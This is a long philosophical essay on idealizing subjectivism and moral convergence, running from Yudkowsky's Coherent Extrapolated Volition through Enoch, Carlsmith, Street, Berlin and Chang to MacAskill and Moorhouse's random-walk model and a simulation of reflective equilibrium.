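In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied idealization to the whole of humanity. He was looking for a goal to give to a machine far more intelligent than people. He thought that any list of moral principles would leave out much of what people care about, and that programmers had no special right to choose for everybody else. So he proposed that the machine predict what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that prediction.

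His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is for box B, even though he decided on box A. For humanity, the machine would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further in each other's company. Knowing more would change Fred's choice of box. Thinking faster would let people notice better plans that they would otherwise need another week to find.

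Being more the people we wish we were is a bigger change. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but he really just hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. The machine also has to predict how people would influence one another, since nobody would develop the same values alone.

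These predictions will often be poor. Yudkowsky says that a volition has "spread" when the machine can't predict which of several things a person would want, and "muddle" when the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. He measures "distance" by how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little muddle or spread, and few others strongly disagree.

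In Yudkowsky's proposal, the strength and clarity of preferences matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Where wishes conflict, he requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, the machine shouldn't make people fill their lives with cheesecake, though it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. Where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable, the machine should leave options open, and if they are too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it should call a programmer or shut down safely.

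If extrapolated humanity remained split between Narveson and Pummer, a machine that followed these rules would presumably neither fill other planets with happy people nor make it impossible to do so later. Pummer might reply that every century of empty planets is an enormous loss. A rule that favours preventing action over taking it is therefore not neutral between the two philosophers.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules within two days. He worried that they would make it too hard to agree on improvements to the procedure, so he decided to treat them as features that humanity might choose later. The initial procedure only has to be good enough to find out what procedure people would want, which could be a completely different one. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

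A realist could support the proposal too. If some moral argument would convince every open-minded person who heard it, the extrapolation would include their being convinced by it. Yudkowsky makes this point, although he doubts that such an argument exists. His own position is closer to idealizing subjectivism, since he proposes to call whatever he would answer under the better conditions "the right answer".

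Critics doubt that the wishes would cohere. *CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contends that people differ much more in their distant ideals than in how they think about what is in front of them. If so, making everyone more like the person they wish to be would drive them apart, and it would be better to combine people's wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. But if Fred's whole village wrongly believes that the diamond is in box A, combining their wishes first produces firm agreement on the wrong box.

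Other critics doubt that extrapolation reveals what people want. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who cares whether a large randomized simulation would eventually die out. Education could turn the first person into the second, but it is hard to believe that the hunter-gatherer wanted to know about the simulation all along. *coherent extrapolated dreaming* objects that Yudkowsky has no theory of what makes something capable of becoming wise. He jokes that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition. The plant is easy to rule out, but choosing between two well-read versions of Fred would require the missing theory.

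Some researchers still appeal to what people aspire to. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want developers to train AI for competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even where users reward flattery, because people aspire to these qualities when they reflect on the AI they would like to deal with. However, they write the list in advance, which Yudkowsky hoped to avoid.

### Enoch's question

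In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch, whose defence of realism appeared in the last section, asks why a subjectivist should consult an improved version of a person rather than the person as they are. Sobel's account of the argument begins with someone who wants to know the time. That person has good reason to charge their watch's battery, because a working watch is more likely to show the right time. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could not be wrong, so accuracy would be no reason to repair it. Similarly, it makes sense to consult a calm and informed person if there is an independent truth about value that such a person is more likely to find. If there isn't, Enoch sees no reason to prefer what people would want when calm and informed to what they want now.

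A subjectivist could answer that present desires give absurd results. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would make her miserable. Enoch agrees that idealized desires give better results. But if that is the only reason to use them, the theory looks rigged, because its defenders seem to know already which results are good and to be adjusting the procedure to get them.

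Lewis pointed out that idealizing fits what people do. When they are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is something to find out.

Sobel's answer concerns theories of well-being, which say what is good for a person. He compares idealization to finding out which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. A careful tester would have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester can do all this without any idea of which flavour ought to win. These precautions give the taster a more accurate impression of each flavour. There are facts about what a flavour is like, even if no flavour is best apart from what the taster likes. A desire that rests on a false impression is in a sense not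 for the real thing, so a subjectivist has a reason to discount it. Sobel says the idealized person needs what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of what each option would be like.

Enoch also thinks that only a person's actual desires can connect them to their good without alienating them from it. Sobel finds this hard to believe. A visitor who asks locals about restaurants is happy to rely on the desires she would form if she knew what they know, and few people feel alienated from a dessert just because they haven't tried it.

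Sobel's answer works well for Alfred and for the doomed marriage, where people are wrong about what something is like. It doesn't help with Harriet, who may foresee her co-worker's failure perfectly and want it all the more. To say that Harriet is mistaken, a subjectivist needs a further reason to favor one of her desires over the other.

Enoch exempts revisionary theories from his objection. A subjectivist may admit that ordinary talk about value assumes realism, and propose a replacement that keeps as much of that talk as possible, including the practice of idealizing. Sobel observes that Lewis, Brandt, Railton and others offered their theories in this spirit, so Enoch's objection applies to fewer theories than it first seemed to. *Normative Reasons* gives a different reply, using an analogy with colour. Even if being red consists in how things look to people, a theory of colour can specify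 good lighting, because people sometimes misperceive colours. On the paper's view, talk about reasons likewise presupposes only that people can get things wrong. Enoch responds to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

### Doubts about a fully informed self

Before he defended idealization against Enoch, Sobel was one of several philosophers who doubted that anyone could have a perfect forecast. In his example, a woman choosing among all her possible first kisses would have to know what each would be like. But after she has experienced several, she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. Even if her memory were erased each time, she would need the memories back to compare the kisses, and a person who remembers a hundred first kisses may not feel about any of them as she did at the time.

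The same problem arises in judging whole lives. Not knowing much about the alternatives may be part of what it is like to live in a small religious community. Someone who knows everything can't experience that life as its members do, so it is unclear how they could judge it fairly.

David Velleman raised a different difficulty in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). The same facts can move people differently depending on how they picture them, and no way of picturing them is the correct one. Carlsmith describes a man, Denny, who is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation would save several lives. Denny would donate if he vividly imagined the lives. But he could also vividly imagine thirty years of playing the piano. Full information includes both but doesn't determine how long he should dwell on each.

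Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questioned whether a person's fully informed self has authority over what is good for that person. She argued that learning everything would change a person's character, perhaps so much that the original person would have no reason to care what the informed one recommends. A shy man, for example, might not recognise himself in someone who knew what every possible career and marriage was like.

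Requiring less than full information can reduce these problems. Lewis required only an accurate imagination, and Bernard Williams required only that people have no relevant false beliefs. Sobel still thinks theories based on informed desires are the most plausible accounts of well-being available. But a less demanding procedure corrects fewer errors, and somebody has to decide which errors matter.

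### Galaxy Joe and the persuasive novel

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe, to show how strange a fully informed self might be. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny machines that compute something humans have no concept of. Galaxy Joe says that what they compute is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

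Carlsmith stipulates that he would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. The simplest form of idealizing subjectivism therefore implies that he should give up the puppies. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has gone so far off course that his values no longer have anything to do with Carlsmith's.

Ordinary persuasion raises the same problem. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns it would do the same to her. She may think of it as brainwashing now, but if she reads it, she will think it showed her a better way to live. A realist can say that which judgment is right depends on whether egoism is true. An idealizing subjectivist needs to know whether the altruist's idealization procedure includes reading the novel, because that decides whether altruism or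 egoism is right for her.

One test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any message. If a speaker could talk his audience into anything, they learn little from being talked into egoism. Carlsmith thinks this test rules out too much, since people would have become just as attached to a different home town or family if they had grown up in it. The test also fails to rule out the novel, which might persuade only because of its content.

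### Choosing the procedure

So a subjectivist has to say which procedures count. Carlsmith considers choosing them without regard to the person's attitudes, based on their present attitudes, or based on the attitudes they would have after idealization. He finds problems with all three.

Asking what people would value with full information is the best candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, because they would have nothing left to learn about the world. But Carlsmith thinks it odd to ask this about an ant. One could turn an ant into a godlike mind, but few people would treat that mind as an authority on what the ant really values, and it isn't obvious why humans are different. The order in which people learn things might also affect what they end up valuing. And subjectivists usually accept David Hume's view that facts alone can't settle what to want for its own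 sake. If that is true of a few facts, it is true of all of them, so a person with full information would still have to resolve conflicts like Harriet's.

One could add requirements to the procedure, such as empathy, calm, or a preference for simple principles. In science, preferring simple theories is justified if they are more often true, but that justification is unavailable in ethics if the procedure creates the truth. Requiring people to judge when they are calm rather than passionate already involves a judgment about value.

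Perhaps the person's present attitudes can justify these choices. If Harriet admires calm and wants to be free of sadism, then her improved self should be calm and kind. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about anything else, and their choice of method might depend on the weather or what they ate for breakfast. It is also unclear why Harriet's desire to lose her sadistic desires should count for more than those desires themselves. And if her present views about reflection settle how she should reflect, she can't be wrong about them, even if they would lead her to stop inquiring early and remain deceived forever. Carlsmith thinks that people do question their methods. Someone who learned that her preferred way of reflecting would end her love for her friends might reasonably reject the method rather than give up her friends.

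That suggests asking which procedure she would choose if she were already improved. But this is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Another test is whether people approve of the procedure after going through it, but a good enough brainwasher can make victims grateful for it. Carlsmith also considers having copies of himself check every step of his reasoning, and finds that he can always ask for more checking. If ten copies think about each step for a thousand years, he wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred, or add others to check the checkers.

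These arguments undermine the hope that each person already has a complete set of true values that someone could compute. They don't show that all procedures are equally good.

### How subjectivists can reply

Subjectivists can accept some vagueness. There are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald, and Carlsmith allows that value may be similar. His possible improved selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that those would be mistakes. But the most important questions may fall in the vague part. Someone deciding whether to side with Narveson or Pummer isn't helped by knowing that all her improved selves dislike torture.

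A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests proceeding by small steps, with the people at each step approving the next. People who have stopped fighting wars and fending off disasters are probably better placed than we are to decide how to go on reflecting, so we could trust them with that decision. Yudkowsky's plan to begin with a decent procedure and use it to choose the next one is similar. Small steps avoid the leap to galaxy Joe, but a long series of acceptable steps can still end somewhere that the people who took the first one would have hated. The commenter accepts that even the early steps involve value judgments and may change the balance between a person's conflicting desires, and thinks that the easy improvements soon run out.

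Someone can also hold the view provisionally. Carlsmith used to reason that idealizing was a safe bet whichever theory was true. If there are independent moral truths and reflection can find them, idealizing leads to them. If reflection can't find them, people were never going to do better. And if idealizing subjectivism is true, idealizing is exactly right. He is now less comfortable with this argument, because it assumes that "do your idealization procedure" is a definite instruction.

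Carlsmith responds by treating idealized selves as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply refuse to follow such a self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact he has to respond to. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing. Carlsmith says he hasn't worked out how such a choice could be anything but arbitrary when there is no standard for it to meet. The more he relies on choice, the less he can say about how people could be mistaken about their values, and accounting for such mistakes was much of the reason to idealize.

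### Moral uncertainty without moral truths

A morally uncertain subjectivist is unsure what she would conclude after more thought. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (Lukas Gloor, 2022) describes her as uncertain about her idealized values, the ones she would have if she were perfectly wise and informed. She can make progress by thinking now, much as someone can estimate the result of a long calculation without finishing it.

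To make this precise, Gloor describes a place to think, such as a quiet mansion by a lake with a superintelligent AI adviser. A visitor could talk to simulated philosophers or run experiments on simulated copies of herself to see whether reading Singer earlier or later in life would have changed her views. When she is ready, she tells the adviser exactly what she values, and the values she states are her idealized values.

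Even this mansion isn't neutral. If she is alone there for years, loneliness may affect her conclusions, and if she has company, she may come to share her companions' values. The adviser also has to use some philosophical method. Gloor also notes that the rest of the world is paused while she thinks, so nobody needs her help. She might be less likely to devote herself to relieving suffering than if she had formed her values while people around her were suffering.

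If she would reach very different values on different visits, or would never reach any, Gloor calls her values under-defined. Suppose that she would side with Narveson after half of her possible visits and with Pummer after the other half, and that nothing marks either half as better. Then she has no true view about adding happy people to discover, so this would be a case of indeterminacy within a single person rather than ordinary uncertainty. Gloor thinks that values can be more or less under-defined, and that this need not be a problem for people who understand it and don't mind.

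She may have trouble telling which situation she is in. Gloor compares moral theories to mountains in fog. When the fog lifts, she may see a single mountain, as realists expect, or several, as Gloor expects. "Doing good impartially" seems to him like "athletic fitness", which a marathon runner and a sprinter can pursue in different ways without either being mistaken. Someone who sees several mountains may already be committed to one of them, and he thinks she needn't give it up just because others have chosen differently.

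Gloor concludes that people must form convictions at some point, and that there is no single right time to do so. Waiting makes sense for someone who suspects she has missed important options, especially since earlier generations overlooked so many of their own moral errors. But committing early makes sense for someone who understands the options well and fears that a long, strange process of reflection would corrupt values that matter to her. A commenter objected that it can't be safe to commit while people are still so confused about subjects like consciousness and may soon have better technology that lets them think of many new arguments. Gloor replied that by a conviction he means little more than great confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that people with convictions can still listen. But someone who expects to hear much better arguments later has little basis for that confidence.

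## The view that reflection will not lead to one answer

Even if attitudes create value, as idealizing subjectivists think, they can still hope that humanity has a single answer. It would have one if everyone would value much the same things after reflecting well. Sharon Street, who posed the Darwinian dilemma for realists, agrees that attitudes create value, but she thinks nothing guarantees that different people's attitudes would lead them to the same values.

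### Street's constructivism and the coherent Caligula

Street calls her view constructivism. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, describe its core as the idea that people's practical commitments make normative claims true. Normative claims are about what someone ought to do or has reason to do. For Street, such a claim is true for a person if it follows from her practical point of view, which is everything she values together with the ordinary facts. Suppose a smoker cares more about seeing her children grow up than about anything she gets from smoking. Given what smoking does to the lungs, it follows that she has reason to quit, even if she hasn't noticed. She can be wrong about her reasons much as someone can be wrong about what follows from a set of axioms.

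Philosophers often describe constructivism as the view that the right answers are whatever some procedure would produce. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, rejects that description and defines the view by the practical standpoint. She therefore doesn't have to decide how long an improved self should think or which novels it should read. Her view still has difficulty with someone like Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail but wishes she didn't want that. If none of Harriet's other values settles which desire should give way, it isn't clear that anything follows about what she ought to do.

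Some constructivists think that coherence alone would lead people to agree. Christine Korsgaard, drawing on Kant, argues roughly that someone who pursues a goal because she has chosen it treats her own capacity to choose as a source of value, so she can't consistently deny that the same capacity has value in other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantian constructivists think that moral obligations bind all rational beings because the obligations come from their rational nature and not from their desires. If Korsgaard is right, anyone who values anything is already committed to respecting other people, and would realize this by thinking clearly enough.

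Street thinks that nothing so substantial follows merely from valuing something. A selfish man can say without contradicting himself that he values his capacity to choose because it is his. She calls her own version of constructivism Humean, after David Hume, and tests it on Allan Gibbard's imagined character, an ideally coherent Caligula. Gibbard's version of the notoriously cruel Roman emperor wants above all to make other people suffer, knows all the relevant facts, and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people.

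Many philosophers think the case of Caligula refutes Street's view, and she answers them in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). A reader commenting on a post by the philosophy blogger exapologist (2013) highlights her point that people should set aside their linguistic intuitions about moral reasons, since moral reasons may not be the same as reasons overall. We can then say that torture is morally wrong and that Caligula has no moral reason for it. Street denies only that he must be making a mistake if he doesn't care. Everybody else still has excellent reasons to overthrow him. This won't satisfy Parfit or Korsgaard, who wanted to be able to tell Caligula that he has a reason to stop.

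The title of Street's paper refers to a character of Parfit's who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, and Parfit thinks he is plainly irrational. Street distinguishes two versions of the story, which *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference (2009)* explains. In the first, the man's indifference vanishes at midnight, so his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, because on Monday he arranges an operation that he has to endure on Tuesday. In the second, he stays indifferent all through Tuesday, and it is much less obvious that anything is going badly for him. That 2009 paper also argues for a third interpretation, against Street. But she is right that a one-line description of a strange person leaves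 out most of what we would need to know to call him irrational.

That applies to Caligula as well. Someone who valued only other people's suffering would have no vanity and no friends he was fond of, and would be as unlike an actual human being as galaxy Joe is. His example shows that coherence and information don't guarantee decency, but not how far real people would diverge. Maclure, who defends a version of Humean constructivism, emphasises that evolutionary pressures and then a shared history shaped human morality. Creatures with that much in common might well reach similar values after reflection. However, Narveson and Pummer share that background and still disagree about the ethics of creating happy people.

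### Values with no common measure

Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a historian of ideas at Oxford, expected lasting disagreement for a different reason. He thought that there are many objective values, that they conflict, and that there is no common measure for ranking them.

One of Berlin's examples comes from *The Originality of Machiavelli* (1972). In Berlin's reading, Machiavelli recognized two complete ways of life. Republican Rome prized courage, public spirit and a readiness to be ruthless for the sake of the city, while Christianity prizes humility, forgiveness and the salvation of the soul. Nobody can live fully by both, since a ruler who forgives his city's enemies will lose the city. Machiavelli preferred Rome, but Berlin thought Machiavelli had no further standard to prove Christians mistaken.

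Conflict between values does not by itself prevent people from agreeing. A family that can afford a holiday or a new roof, but not both, may have no doubt about which matters more. Berlin also claims that some pairs of values, such as liberty and equality, have no common scale on which to weigh a gain in one against a loss in the other. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) he concluded that a perfect society in which all good things exist together is incoherent, not just hard to build. On that view, there is no single best arrangement of human life for reflection to discover.

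Berlin insisted that his pluralism was not relativism. He thought that people can understand values they don't share, because there are only so many ends that humans can intelligibly pursue. So a defender of convergence can accept much of what he says. Perhaps everyone who reflected well would agree on the list of genuine goods, and that some choices between them have no right answer. Parfit, who thought that some normative questions are indeterminate, would count that as agreement, but people would still have different views about what to do.

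The American philosopher Ruth Chang has studied choices of this kind in more detail, asking what it means for neither of two options to be better. Her example is someone choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy, who knows a great deal about both and can't call either one better. The two careers may not be equally good, because if they were, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. If the law firm offered another $500 a year, the legal career would be better than it was, but it might still not be better than philosophy.

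In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par". Mozart, for example, was a more creative artist than a talentless painter, so at least some musicians and painters can be compared. If the painter improved by tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that any one step would make him no longer comparable with Mozart. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, though neither is better and they aren't equal. In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), John Broome suggests instead that in such cases it is vague which option is better.

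In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Chang argues that when a person's reasons leave a choice open, the person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. For example, a woman who commits herself to philosophy has reasons to stay up reading Kant that her equally thoughtful friend at a law firm lacks. Neither could have worked out which life to choose by reflecting more, and neither has made a mistake.

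This partly answers Carlsmith's worry that choosing one's values would be arbitrary. For Chang, commitment can create reasons only where the other reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can acquire a reason to torture people by committing to it. A critic might object that a reason someone can create at will doesn't constrain her much, because she could presumably get rid of it the same way. Chang can answer that people seem to be bound by commitments they entered freely, such as a commitment to a spouse.

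Narveson and Pummer can't both have what they want for the uninhabited planets unless they strike a bargain, because there is only one set of planets. Two friends can choose different careers without this conflict. Saying that adding happy people is on a par with not adding them doesn't help much either. Broome's argument about the three worlds requires only that adding the woman does not make things worse, which is also true if the two worlds are on a par. Her existence would still cancel out the harm to the man who loses twenty years.

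### The argument from both branches

Street and Berlin start from opposite views about whether values are objective. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, argue that the outlook for convergence is poor whichever view is true. The convergence they discuss requires most people with power both to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it.

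In the longer Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the kind of motivation they mean. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she cares about the poor, but not about doing what is best as such. If she would change course, she is motivated to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that few people today have this second motivation, and that most want more of the various things they like.

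Suppose first that moral realism is true. Those who doubt that reflection will lead to one answer grant that beliefs are then more likely to converge, because everyone is looking for the same thing. But a moral truth that is independent of what people want may not match it, so the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien, and they might not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. If this is impossible, people who suspect that the truth is demanding have a motive to avoid learning it. They might skip a lecture about giving to charity, for example. If it is possible, people may learn the truth and carry on as before, agreeing that they ought to give but not giving.

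The essay's example is a birthday present for your partner. You might strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest reflection, you would see no justification for favouring your partner over a stranger and would spend the money differently. Few people would skip the present for that reason. Having the arguments explained to you might not change your mind, since they might persuade you only after a million years of reflection. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

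A realist can question whether the truth would be so strange. Enoch defends realism on the grounds that natural selection pushed our values toward things that really are good, and if he is right, the truth should look fairly familiar. De Lazari-Radek and Singer trust only the principle that everyone's good matters equally, which leaves a much larger gap between what morality requires and what people want. So a realist who answers Street as they do has more reason to worry about motivation than one who follows Enoch. Singer's readers provide some evidence on both sides, since his argument about famine has persuaded many more people than it has moved to give away most of their money.

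Reflection may change people's motives as well as their beliefs. Someone who rejects the birthday argument today might have different motives after years of thinking about it, and a society that gradually came to accept the conclusion could bring up its children to find it natural. That would take generations of people willing to keep reflecting, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would be willing. They expect many to prefer reflection that can't lead them away from some starting point, such as a religion or a special concern for human beings, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

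If realism is false, the simplest alternative is a subjectivist view on which one outcome is better than another for me if I prefer it. Everyone is then motivated to pursue what is better by their own standard, but people prefer different things, starting with their own survival over other people's. An idealizing subjectivist can hope that everyone's improved selves would agree. They would if there were one objectively correct way to improve a person, but people usually become subjectivists because they distrust the idea of objective correctness in such matters. The Forethought essay says that if each person may reflect in the way that appeals to them, two kinds of choice remain open, and it is hard to see why everyone would make them the same way.

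Some of the choices concern what is valuable. Two people who fully accept classical utilitarianism, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including experiences no human has ever had. If nothing in the experiences themselves marks out their value, the two could easily choose different ones. The essay says that relying on shared human preferences to make them agree would be like relying on two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack. People who aren't utilitarians have even more to settle, such as whether beauty or knowledge matters apart from anyone's welfare, how to weigh one good against another, and whether the tenth billion of something is worth as much as the first.

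Other choices concern how to reflect, such as how much weight to give first intuitions. Carlsmith ran into the same problem when he looked for the right idealization procedure. MacAskill and Moorhouse call all of these undecided choices "free parameters".

Free parameters are a problem because they make complete agreement less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten questions to settle, and that after reflection two people have a 70% chance of agreeing on each. If the questions are independent, the chance that they agree on all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. With thirty questions, it is about 2 in 100,000.

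The result depends heavily on the 70% figure. If reflection raised the chance of agreement on each question to 95%, the two people would agree on all ten about 60% of the time. A 95% chance may be too much to expect, but we can't infer how likely people are to agree on each question just from there being many open questions.

The questions are probably not independent either. Someone who decides that only experiences matter has also decided that beauty nobody sees is worthless, that knowledge is valuable only for its effects, and that a satisfied desire is no benefit to a person who never learns of it. Agreement on one deep question can therefore bring agreement on several others. Suppose that half of all pairs of people share a basic outlook and agree on each question 95% of the time, while the other half agree only 45% of the time. The average rate of agreement on each question is still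 70%, but the chance that a randomly chosen pair agrees on all ten rises from 3% to about 30%. If the answer to one question determined the answers to all the others, that chance would be 70%.

However, correlation makes agreement more likely almost only between people who share an outlook. Under these assumptions, two people with different outlooks have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of agreeing on everything. Humanity would then be divided into camps that agree a good deal internally but very little with each other, roughly as philosophers are now divided about population ethics.

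How much disagreement matters depends partly on how many different futures would be close to the best possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, based on an earlier essay in the same series, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. On that assumption, two utilitarians who favour slightly different experiences may each regard the other's ideal future as nearly worthless. Someone who thinks that many different futures would be about equally good need not worry much about disagreement on most of the ten questions.

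### Reflection as a random walk

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if human values are fairly similar now, people have done very little reflecting, so their values could still diverge. They compare this to two people walking from the same spot in any direction. After 10 metres the two are bound to be close together, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. The Forethought essay also describes reflection as an at least partly random walk through a space of possible views.

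The two pictures imply very different amounts of divergence. If people walk in straight lines, the distance between them grows in proportion to how far they walk, so walking 100 miles instead of 10 metres multiplies it by about 16,000. Random walkers keep changing direction and undoing some of their progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse model the walks in two dimensions and note that the expected distance between two random walkers grows only in proportion to the square root of time. This distance is √2 times the expected distance of either walker from the start.

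If each walker takes steps of length one in random directions, the gap between them after *n* steps is the sum of one walker's steps minus the sum of the other's, so 2*n* independent steps contribute to it. These steps are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, so the average squared gap is 2*n*. A typical gap is therefore √(2*n*), which is about 4.5 after 10 steps and 141 after 10,000, so a thousand times as much reflection leaves the walkers about 32 times as far apart.

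OscarD, a commenter on their post, thought the general effect was right but objected that nothing justifies the choice of two dimensions. Moorhouse agreed that the choice was arbitrary and only suited the diagram. He added that people diverge faster in higher dimensions. This is true if each extra dimension gives them another way to move, but if their steps have a fixed length, the formula is the same in any number of dimensions.

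Now suppose that something pulls both walkers toward the same point, moving each a tenth of the way there before every step. This shortens the gap between them by 10%, which reduces the squared gap by 19%. The two new steps then add 2 to the squared gap on average. It stops growing when the reduction equals the addition, at 2 divided by 0.19, or about 10.5. The gap therefore settles near 3.2, however long the walkers go on. A pull of only 1% holds it near 10.

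| Steps taken by each walker | Typical gap with no pull | With a 1% pull | With a 10% pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

After ten steps, it would be nearly impossible to tell a weak pull from none by looking at the gap, although the difference is enormous in the long run. If people really have reflected very little so far, their present agreement is poor evidence for convergence, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say, and their present disagreement is also poor evidence against it.

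The dispute is about whether there is a pull toward one answer and where it comes from. A realist will say that it comes from the truth. The Forethought essay describes two ways this could work. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for its rivals, or the value of an experience might be present in the experience itself, inclining whoever has it to believe that it is good. Either would affect aliens and AI systems as well as humans.

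Shared psychology could also provide a pull. Human beings have similar emotions, childhoods and pains, and might return to the same concerns whenever their thinking strayed too far. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is a common view that human beings would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. They find this less plausible than either general convergence or almost none, because they think our shared preferences are too unspecific to settle so many free parameters. The pull would also be shared only while people's psychology stayed similar. With advanced technology, some might enhance their bodies, and others might become digital minds and then redesign themselves in many different ways. If each kind of person were drawn to a different point, they would end up about as far apart as those points are.

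Even if shared psychology pulled people strongly toward the same answer, it would do so whether or not that answer was right. An idealizing subjectivist needn't mind this, but a realist should, because human beings might all be drawn toward the same mistake.

Conversation might also bring people closer to one answer. OscarD suggested that although most people do no more than polite society demands, a few seek the good for its own sake and steadily influence the rest over many generations. Moorhouse replied that this requires better views to be more persuasive on average, and that bad views may spread more easily even among people who reason very well. OscarD conceded that a popular view need not be true, but he thought that some people's search for the truth would still slightly favour true views unless those were especially hard to spread. He said this could well be so if the moral truth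 is very convoluted, though he hoped that a simpler and more popular view might come close to it.

### A simulation of reflective equilibrium

People who seek reflective equilibrium change their views because a principle has clashed with a judgment about a case, not at random. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a computer model of this process to find out when a community whose members each follow the method would end up with the same principle.

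The simulated community has ten agents. A case is a string of five yes-or-no features, which makes 32 possible cases. A rule has a central case and a tolerance, and it covers every case that differs from the central one in no more than that proportion of features. Tolerances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give 128 possible rules, leaving out the trivial ones that cover every case or none. Two agents picking rules at random would match less than 1% of the time.

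Each agent starts with a rule and goes through the cases one by one. Some cases carry an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When a case carries no intuition, or one that fits the rule, the agent sorts it by the rule. When the intuition and the rule conflict, the agent can change its central case, change its tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case. Some agents mostly change the central case, others mostly change the tolerance, and a third type picks among the four responses at random. No agent may make a change that would overturn a verdict it has already given. If it can't accommodate an intuition without doing so, it puts the case aside, drops the intuition, and later sorts the case by the rule. This guarantees that every agent reaches its own equilibrium.

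Applying these rules to Singer's pond shows how two agents can reach different conclusions. Suppose the relevant features are that the victim is near, nobody else can help, helping requires little sacrifice, it is certain to work, and the victim is a child. Both agents start with the pond, which has all five features, and a tolerance of 0.4, so they accept a duty to help in any case that differs from the pond in at most two features. Both prefer to resolve conflicts by changing their tolerance. Both have the intuition that there is no duty to help a distant child whom others could also help, and neither has an intuition about a nearby rescue that requires a large sacrifice and might fail.

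The first agent considers the distant child first. The case differs from the pond in two features, so the rule includes it but the agent's intuition excludes it. The agent lowers its tolerance to 0.2 and rejects the case. It then rejects the costly rescue, which also differs in two features. The second agent starts with the costly rescue and accepts it, because the rule includes it and the agent has no intuition against it. When this agent considers the distant child, it can't lower its tolerance without overturning its earlier verdict, so it drops the intuition and eventually accepts a duty to help the child. The two agents start with the same rule and intuitions and handle conflicts the same way, and differ only in which case they consider first.

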